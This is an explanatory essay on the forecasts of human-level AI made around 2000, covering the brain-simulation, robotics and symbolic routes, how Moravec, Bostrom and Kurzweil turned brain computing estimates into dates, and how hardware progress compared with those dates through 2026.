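# Brain simulation, robotics and symbolic AI as routes to human-level intelligence: the forecasts made around 2000 and how they fared

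## What were the three routes, and what counted as human level?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do the range of mental work a person can. Around 2000, researchers were trying to reach it by three main routes. Some hoped to reproduce the brain inside a computer. Others built robots, expecting intelligence to develop as the machines sensed and acted in the physical world. A third group wrote human knowledge down as symbols and rules that a program could reason with. Supporters of each route predicted in print when it would succeed, and a few writers compared the routes by which would succeed first.

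In the short essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Hans Moravec, who had long directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, compared reasoning programs, simulated nervous systems and robots, and asked which would succeed first. His answer was a mixture, with robots contributing the most. A few years earlier, Time magazine had profiled two of the competing researchers: Douglas Lenat, whose team in Austin, Texas, was typing common sense into a computer one statement at a time, and Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who was developing a robot on the model of a human infant. Lenat and Brooks disagreed about what thinking is, so they were not quite racing for the same goal, though people likened them to Amundsen and Scott racing for the South Pole in 1911.

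### The three routes

Brain simulation starts from the one existing example of general intelligence, the human brain. Its supporters saw intelligence as information processing that other hardware could do as well as nerve tissue. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favored a loose version that did not require copying the biology in detail. Neuroscientists would find the few learning rules the brain uses and roughly how a newborn's cortex is wired, engineers would build a similar network, and cameras, microphones and robot limbs would supply it with experience. The strictest version is whole brain emulation, also called uploading, in which technicians would scan a particular brain, map its neurons and connections in three dimensions, and run the map as software. A representative project is Blue Brain, which the Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched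 in May 2005. Its first target was a detailed replica of a single column of cortex, with 10,000 neurons, and its researchers named the entire brain as a later goal. Moravec did not expect simulation to win, but he saw its appeal. He thought that, given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, the remaining work would be enormous but would not require anyone to work out how thinking is done.

Embodied robotics is the view that intelligence has to grow out of sensing and acting in the physical world. Brooks's project was Cog, a vaguely human-shaped robot with cameras for eyes and eight microprocessors running many small programs, none of them in overall charge. He told *Time* that Lenat's program could never have "a deep experience of the world". Without senses, its facts were only symbols connected to other symbols. Brooks denied the view critics often attributed to him, that an intelligent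 machine needs no internal picture of the world at all. In a passage that the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* reproduces, he rejected the traditional kind of picture, an objective model in which the machine identifies every object and tracks it over time, but allowed partial models. Moravec also favored this route. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, no human-scale intelligence ever developed from conscious reasoning downward, whereas evolution built ours on top of perception and movement.

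Supporters of symbolic AI held that intelligence consists mostly of knowledge, together with explicit rules for drawing conclusions from it. Lenat's project, Cyc, took its name from "encyclopedia". In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his team typed in, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because readers already know them, but Lenat argued that a program would stay stuck until somebody supplied them. He thought word statistics would not settle whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", though anyone who knows a little about boxes and pens sees it at once. He concluded that people had to enter this knowledge by hand first, and that learning from text could come afterwards.

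Symbolic AI is a top-down approach because it starts from reasoning and knowledge. Brain simulation and robotics are bottom-up because brain simulation starts from neurons and robotics from perception and movement. The choice between the two directions is as old as the field. At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess, or to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it by pointing at things and naming them. He said he did not know the answer and recommended trying both.

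### Missed promises and Moravec's paradox

By 2000 AI had a long record of failed forecasts, despite early successes. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John Shaw, found proofs about as well as a novice logician, and within ten years other programs were solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Moravec recalled in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that experts in the 1950s had expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. Nils Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* compared this history to a mountain climb. The first pitches are easy, and the climbers announce that the summit is near. Then commentators point out that every success so far has come on "limited" terrain, and many of the climbers wander off into green valleys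 to do useful work on other problems. Nilsson had himself directed work on Shakey, an early mobile robot. Governments also lost patience. In 1989, according to American Heritage, the Pentagon dropped a "smart truck" meant to operate on its own on a battlefield.

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* describes the results as a shock. The pure reasoning programs did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed, doing much worse than a six-month-old child. The observation that adult reasoning is easier to program than an infant's ability to see and move is called Moravec's paradox.

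The gap was still there in the 1990s. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a modest computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. But Moravec judged that the decade's smartest commercial mobile robots barely matched insects.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things very well without noticing how. Calculation and other paperwork are at most ten thousand years old, and people do them badly and with effort, in small steps that they can describe and a programmer can therefore write down. Perception also involves far more data. A long division uses a handful of digits, whereas eyes and ears, as Moravec pointed out, process megabytes of raw data every second. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan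 reads the paradox as a statement about which problems AI researchers found worth working on, and doesn't think it predicts which ones will prove hard. Around 2000, though, it was a strong argument for the robotics camp, because it implied that thirty years of reasoning programs had dealt with the easy part of the mind.

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, having lost to him the year before. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reports that it had 256 special-purpose chess chips, examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew three and resigned the last. He reported meeting an "alien intelligence" and worried for a while that people behind the scenes were feeding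 the machine ideas. Its builders did not claim it was intelligent. They credited its play to a large store of openings and endgames, a scoring system they had tuned with grandmasters, and speed. According to American Heritage, most of the public later came to agree with the builders and decided that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. The match was weak evidence about the three routes, because Deep Blue had beaten the best human player at something people had long treated as a mark of intelligence but could do nothing else.

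### Counting operations

Forecasters measured both computers and brains in operations per second, or ops. An operation is one small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, or about 10^6 ops. According to Moravec, who drew on thirty years of work on robot vision, 1 MIPS is enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to get a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. High-end desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS in about 1999. He estimated 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops, for a whole human brain.

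Deep Blue was worth only about a thousand MIPS on tasks other than chess, but it examined 200 million chess positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so it would need roughly 3 million MIPS to match that speed, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec counted this in favor of his figure, arguing that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times larger or smaller would have fitted the match equally well if a different efficiency were assumed.

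Forecasters used Moore's law to turn such numbers into dates. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. By the late 1990s forecasters were using the term more loosely, to mean that the computing power a given sum of money buys doubles every one to two years. Over a decade, a doubling time of twelve months multiplies computing power about a thousandfold, while one of eighteen months multiplies it only about a hundredfold. Bostrom used both doubling times, and doubted that the law had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years.

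Moravec also used these units to excuse the missed promises. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines as their funding shrank and their numbers grew. They ended the period with about the same 1 MIPS they had started with, which is roughly insect level on his scale. If he was right, the old failures were weak evidence about what AI could do on faster machines. Some AI researchers thought that computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. In their view, counting operations could not predict when human-level AI would arrive.

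### What "human level" meant

The least demanding sense of "human level" was hardware equivalence, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as forecasters estimate a brain needs. This is easy to check, but reaching it doesn't make a computer intelligent. In a postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's supercomputer Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and remarked that general AI seemed to have seen no dramatic breakthrough in recent years.

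Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then has to say which is which. Turing deliberately left out the body because he saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. This is a modest standard, since the machine would have to fool only about three interrogators in ten. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party version with GPT-4.5, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their interrogators took it for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations,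 according to the A Medley of Potpourri blog post *Artificial general intelligence* (2026). They were therefore right about 27 percent of the time, compared with Turing's maximum of 70 percent.

Lenat's milestone was a program that could learn by reading. He told Time that once Cyc had another million or so rules, people would no longer need to enter its knowledge by hand, because it would read the encyclopedia and ask questions about whatever it didn't understand. A program could reach this milestone without being able to recognize a cup.

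Roboticists wanted physical ability as well. Moravec was aiming at a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being. Nilsson proposed an employment test, which machines pass if they can do the jobs that people do for pay. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, ranks this as harder than AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "robot college student" test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes the way human students do and earns its degree. A machine can do part of such a test without doing the rest. Large language models now pass university-level exams, as A Medley of Potpourri notes, but they haven't taken the classes.

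Bostrom's title refers to a still higher standard, superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He expected it to follow soon after human-level AI, because machines at that level could help build better ones, but a date for superintelligence is still not a date for human-level AI.

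"Human level" would have stayed somewhat vague even with an agreed test. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine might look clearly superhuman. Cost is another source of vagueness, because a machine that matches a worker at unlimited expense could arrive well before one cheap enough for an employer to choose over the worker. The length of that gap is hard to estimate.

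Bostrom's forecast of 2004 to 2008 and Moravec's of 2040 are more than thirty years apart because they are for different events. Both men used the same figure of 10^14 ops, which Bostrom had taken from Moravec. Bostrom's dates are for the world's fastest experimental supercomputers reaching that speed, whatever programs they might be running. Moravec's date is for a finished robot with its software written. When Moravec considered supercomputers alone, in 1998, he wrote that the biggest machines of a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match a human mind, which puts him within a few years of Bostrom.

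## How was the brain's computing power turned into a date?

The forecasters estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, took the speed of a current computer, and counted the doublings between the two. They disagreed mostly about the estimate for the brain. Moravec estimated how much computing a program needs to do the job of one small part of the brain, then scaled up to the whole. Bostrom used Moravec's result as his low figure and got a higher one by counting the signals that pass between neurons.

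### The retina estimate

Moravec chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and engineers had already imitated it. It contains about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along the million fibers of the optic nerve. Each fiber signals whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. At about ten images a second, that makes 10 million detections a second.

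Robot vision programs do comparable work on video images, and Moravec put their cost at about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

10^6 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. In *The Universal Robot* he had compared this to the power of a Cray 2, one of the world's leading supercomputers. A human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so he multiplied by 10^5 and arrived at 10^14 ops.

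Scaling by volume is the shakiest step. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), published in the same journal as Moravec's article, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusual sample. It is flat, highly optimized and much the same all over, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing. Sandberg also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, when a smaller multiplier actually gives a lower result, between 10^12 and 10^13 ops.

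Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons take about as much of an animal's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should maximize the computing done in each cubic centimeter, however many cells that takes. He admitted that the retina could mislead in either direction. Because it has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved unusually efficient circuits, or it may have been unable to use better designs available to the rest of the brain. His method has the advantage of starting from what the whole retina does, and a 1,000-MIPS computer gives similar results whatever goes on inside the cells. Moravec could therefore answer another commenter, Paul Hughes, who complained that he had ignored the protein scaffolding inside neurons.

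Moravec's total allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Engineers had such programs for the retina but not for the parts of the brain that plan or talk. Bostrom saw that if people can work out how to write such programs only by first building and studying a whole artificial brain, the low figure becomes usable only after human-level AI already exists.

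### Counting synapses

Bostrom's high figure needs no shortcuts. He took 10^11 neurons, gave each one 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second, and counted every signal as 5 bits:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17.

His answer was 10^17 ops. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not have to copy all of them. If the exact timing of signals matters, tracking it would raise the figure tenfold, but he left the figure unchanged because his other inputs were probably too high.

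Sandberg's own estimate fell in between. He grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second per link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 operations per second.

Moravec distrusted counting switching events because a circuit's wiring can make an enormous difference to how much useful work a given number of them does. He wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's calculation, which treats five bits crossing a synapse as five computer operations without any program to show that they are. But Bostrom was using the result as an upper limit, so overcounting does little harm.

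Both men checked that computers would not reach the required memory later than the required speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes. This gave one byte of memory for each operation per second of speed, about the ratio that ordinary computers had kept throughout their history.

### From operations to years

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. The number of doublings needed to reach a target is

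n = log2(target ÷ 1.5 × 10^12),

and multiplying n by the doubling time gives the wait in years. The unrounded results are as follows.

| Target | Multiple of the 1997 machine | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 67 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 |
| 10^17 ops | 67,000 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 167,000 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 |

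Bostrom's published dates were 2004 to 2008 for the low estimate of the brain's computing power and 2015 to 2024 for the high one. The 2008 date results only from rounding the 6.1 doublings up to seven. The high dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 better than the 10^17 he wrote down.

These discrepancies matter little, because the method turns large errors about the brain into small errors in the date. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as the forecaster thought, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of 2,500, but his earliest and latest dates are only twenty years apart. This made the forecasts seem more reliable than the neuroscience behind them, and the errors in the date stayed small only as long as computing power kept doubling on schedule.

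Bostrom allowed up to another decade after these dates for AI researchers to get machines as fast. Moravec based his date on cheap computers, because he saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to produce one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their brains cost about $1,000. A good desktop computer reached 1,000 MIPS in about 1999, which was 16.6 doublings short of his target. It would reach the target in 2016 if speed doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in 2032 if it doubled every two years. Moravec believed the doubling time had already shrunk from two years after the war to twelve months in the late 1990s, so his published date for home computers, before 2030, left a margin for slower progress.

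### How Moravec's figure and date moved

By 1998 Moravec had been making such forecasts for more than twenty years, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) traces how they changed. In the early 1970s he was working on stereo vision at Stanford and soon found that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, taught that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at roughly 10^12 ops by comparing its switching events with those in computer circuits. In 1974 he thought that a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, linked together, might reach this in about ten years, for a few billion dollars and with an effort on the scale of the Apollo program.

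In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the brain with a PDP-10 computer in two ways. For vision, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image, while the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one. The computer was therefore 1.6 million times too slow, though he reduced this to somewhat over 100,000 times by allowing for work a clever program could skip. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. This gave 4 × 10^13 bits a second, against at most 10^7 for the computer, and he called the gap about a million.

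Moravec calculated that matching a human brain would take a million machines, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. At $1,000 each when bought in quantity, they would cost a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that, so that a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain by 1986. He kept the ten-year estimate in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), but it was badly wrong. In 1991 he called the Cray 2 a world-leading supercomputer and credited it with a billion computations a second, a thousandth of what he had expected a million dollars to buy by 1986.

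| When | Brain estimate | How he got it | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 ops | Switching events | A million linked chips, a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s | Vision and neuron switching | Linked processors, $1 million | 1986 |
| Late 1970s | No new figure | No new method | Supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
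| Mid-1980s | 10^13 ops | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 ops | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The predicted date in this table moved from 1984 to 2030 mostly because he assumed a smaller budget for the machine. The first assumption he gave up was that anybody would pay for a crash program. Between 1974 and the late 1990s, his allowance fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of a few million. Waiting for prices to fall that far takes 21 or 22 doublings in computing power per dollar, or more than thirty years at eighteen months each. Over the same period, the brain estimate rose a hundredfold, which requires another 6.6 doublings, or about ten years. Together, the two changes account for nearly all of the delay.

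The dates in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* also depend on the budget. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The supercomputer came early. Moravec recorded that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. These forecasts were about hardware, though in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has an imaginary Moravec announce that the book projects strong AI for about 2010.

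### Was slow hardware what held AI back?

We can use a hardware date to predict when AI will arrive only if computing power sets the pace. Moravec argued from history that it did. For thirty years, AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS of computing power. Their machines cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990, because they had used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Then the power available to a single AI program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs started to read print, recognize speech and drive vehicles across country. Chess also supported the argument, since computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines throughout this history and the programs had kept improving.

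McCarthy had answered an early version of this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's factor of a million. He also proposed testing Moravec's claim on existing machines, since a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one if people are willing to wait. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one picture completely, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could have shown it on a single picture. This is a strong objection to any claim that only speed was missing. Moravec's better argument was that slow computers held back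 experiments. His program for steering a camera-guided vehicle took several minutes per image, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped, and he could not reasonably try ideas that made it ten times slower.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which computers mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed up AI by dismissing nearly all researchers and giving their computers to the few who remained. If it depended on the best machine any AI researcher had, Moravec needed evidence about those machines, and Hanson thought some groups had used far faster ones before 1990. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Progress in chess, speech and image analysis tracked hardware, but many researchers had avoided these fields because they looked limited by computing power. They chose problems that seemed limited by a lack of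 knowledge, and nobody had shown that faster machines would help with those.

Moravec replied that pooling equipment would have gained less than it seemed. Taking the equipment from 99 percent of AI sites and giving it to the rest would have multiplied each remaining researcher's computing power by a hundred, he said, putting them about seven years ahead. But the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. He had also found the fast machines disappointing. He never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, when his desktop workstation already gave him 20.

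Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the deal was still good, since a hundredth of the researchers with a tenth of the money would each have ten times as much to spend. Moravec then wrote down a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and computing costs halve every year. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, so it arrives in year 20. If a funder dismisses half of the researchers and spends the money on computers, the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125 researchers left it is ready in year 17, and with ten in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because he thought discovery depends partly on luck and a larger group has more chances of being lucky.

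By this point Moravec had conceded a good deal. If researchers need many trials as well as fast machines, hardware alone does not fix the date, and Hanson observed that the model still lacked any account of how many trials are needed or what each one costs. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Asked whether faster computers would also help AI acquire knowledge, Moravec said only that the founders of the field had made a mistake in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He kept the weaker claim that "under current circumstances" computing power was the pacing factor. In the same set of comments, the AI researcher Włodzisław Duch cited the Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. This large 1980s effort had advertised how many logical inferences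 per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little.

Yudkowsky's later criticism goes further, comparing such forecasts to predicting that AI will arrive when computers use 20 watts, as a brain does. Matching the brain's use of one resource does not show that a machine can do anything with it. This criticism applies less to Moravec than the comparison implies, because he had some evidence that robots and chess programs improved as their computers did, though he had none for reasoning or common sense.

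### What happened to the hardware

The dates held up well as hardware forecasts. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops by October 2005, so Moravec's threshold was crossed within Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. That speed implies a doubling time of just under thirteen months since 1997. Bostrom was too optimistic only in a postscript of August 2000, where he expected Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 ops by about 2005. The high threshold was also crossed within its window. Summit, the fastest machine of June 2018, had a theoretical peak of 1.9 × 10^17 ops, and Japan's Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, had reached 4 × 10^17 by 2020.

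Growth at the top has been slower since then. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It is about five times as fast as Fugaku was six years earlier, so the top speed doubled about every two and a half years. If the brain had needed a thousand times more computing power than Bostrom's high figure, this slower growth would have made his method badly wrong.

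However, the ranking now omits much of the world's computing. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centers are absorbing the new hardware and that the November list had the fewest new systems in the ranking's 33 years. The Chinese reporter 翁 (2026) cites in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that installed AI computing equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10^15 low-precision operations a second per chip, that is enough for some 150 million brains on Moravec's figure, or 60,000 on Bostrom's unrounded one. Moravec was much too cautious in assuming that nobody would spend large sums on machines for AI until they were cheaper than people. When a commenter named David Villa asked him why a government or company wouldn't spend twenty million dollars just to prove it possible, he answered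 that too few people saw a need or expected it to pay off.

Cheap machines also arrived roughly on time. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10^14 operations a second for roughly $10,000. By 2025 Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that sold for about $2,000, managed about 10^14 operations a second at ordinary precision and more than ten times that at very low precision. Whether the $1,000 target has been met depends on which precision one counts, but "before 2030" looks right to within a few years. It was less expected that the power would come from graphics chips. Another commenter, Dan Clemmensen, had argued in 1998 that specialized hardware might provide it sooner, and Moravec replied that the advantage of such hardware might be fleeting.

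The choice of arithmetic also affects the measured speed of supercomputers. Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark, and so do the counts of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point) that engineers now use. The American machine El Capitan scores 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard test, which uses long, precise numbers, and 16.7 × 10^18 on a test that allows shorter ones.

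Estimates of the brain's computing power have improved much less than computers have. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 below 10 percent. His range runs from Moravec's mid-1980s figure to Bostrom's 1998 figure. Carlsmith gave less weight to the retina method, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computation it would take to reproduce everything a retina does.

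Writers in 2026 still choose different numbers for the brain's computing power. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17. The low end of that range counts only the spikes that cross synapses. Adding the processing inside each neuron and the slower chemical signals around it raises the estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher figure, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18, because it assumes that 86 billion neurons fire as fast as they physically can and counts 1,000 to 10,000 operations for each firing.

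All of these estimates are of the computing power needed to match what the brain does or to run fairly simple models of its neurons. Copying its biology could take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10^12 to 10^28, including three from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom. They estimated that simulating firing neurons would take 10^18 operations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2019, about three years before one did. Including the cell's chemistry raised the estimate to 10^25 and pushed the date back to 2044. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

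A figure in operations per second also leaves out memory and training. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Training is a larger omission, since a system that learns has to run many times before it performs well. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he imagined factories training robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but he did not allow for it in his date.

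## When was brain simulation expected to succeed, and what came of it?

Fast enough computers arrived roughly when the forecasters expected them, so whether brain simulation succeeded came to depend on neuroscience. The amount of neuroscience required varied with what people wanted to copy. To upload someone, scientists would have to record that person's brain down to the connections that hold the memories. Engineers who wanted only the brain's design could piece it together from many brains and ignore individual differences. They would need even less neuroscience if they copied only the brain's learning rules and let a network learn the rest from experience.

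### Kurzweil's plan to scan the brain

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) described uploading and reverse engineering (working out the brain's design by examining it). For an upload, a scanner outside the skull would have to record even the tiny sacs of chemicals at the synapses, where he thought learning takes place. Kurzweil expected researchers to begin with people who had recently died, because they don't move. Reverse engineering would be easier because researchers would need to scan only samples of the brain to learn how each region is connected. The exact position of a nerve fiber would matter less than the overall pattern.

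Kurzweil argued that the brain is a proven design that took evolution several billion years to develop and that anyone can study. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he gave the example of speech recognition software he had helped develop. He said it understands speech much more accurately because it transforms sound in the same way as the early auditory cortex. This is good evidence that engineers can benefit from copying a brain region that neuroscientists already understand, but weaker evidence about planning or language, where nobody knew what to copy.

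He expected a personal computer to match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. These dates are early because he assumed twice the usual pace of progress. In his version of Moore's law, the number of computing elements and the speed of each both double every eighteen months, so a neural computer becomes four times as powerful in that time. He started from a neural computer about 150 million times slower than his figure for the brain, a gap of about 27 doublings. Two doublings every eighteen months would close that gap in 20 years, whereas the usual one would have taken until about 2033.

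Kurzweil thought human-level AI would take more than fast hardware, and he expected it to arrive later than the hardware. At a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in October 2000, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he suggested that machines would be as intelligent as a human by 2030. He was counting on brain scanning to improve exponentially, as computers had. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, replied that society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. The computer scientist David Gelernter objected to the idea of moving a mind, saying that software can run on a different computer but one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain. His objection does not apply to uploading as Kurzweil described it, because the computer would reproduce the original brain, including its wiring.

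Scanning has been the weak point. In 1992 Kurzweil believed that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could already show single cell bodies in living tissue, and that bigger magnets would reveal individual nerve fibers. By 2000 he favored scanning from inside, by moving a tiny sensor to every position in the brain. Neither method has produced a wiring map of a living human brain. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Researchers who want to see synapses still have to slice dead tissue and photograph it under a microscope.

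### Bostrom's "wild guess"

Bostrom's looser version of brain simulation required much less knowledge of the brain. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that researchers were close to knowing them. He was more worried about the network's starting structure, because if every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out these circuits one after another.

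Bostrom argued that the cortex probably does not have much specialized content built in. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. In young brains, other areas can often take over the work of even a sizable piece of lost cortex. The cortex also has much the same layers and cell types throughout, and in different species. Human intelligence diverged from that of other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards, which left little opportunity for much specialized content to evolve.

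Bostrom admitted some exceptions. No other brain region can replace the hippocampus, and people who lose it stop learning new facts. Dolphins and whales have larger cortices than people do but no abstract language, so a large general-purpose cortex is not enough to produce it. Bostrom thought the missing factor might be simple, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, but he could not say what it was.

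Kurzweil described the brain as several hundred specialized regions that each process information in their own way. Bostrom accepted that adult brains are specialized but thought that most of this specialization comes from experience. This disagreement affects the forecast date more than any estimate of the brain's speed does, because Kurzweil's view implies hundreds of separate discoveries and Bostrom's implies only a few.

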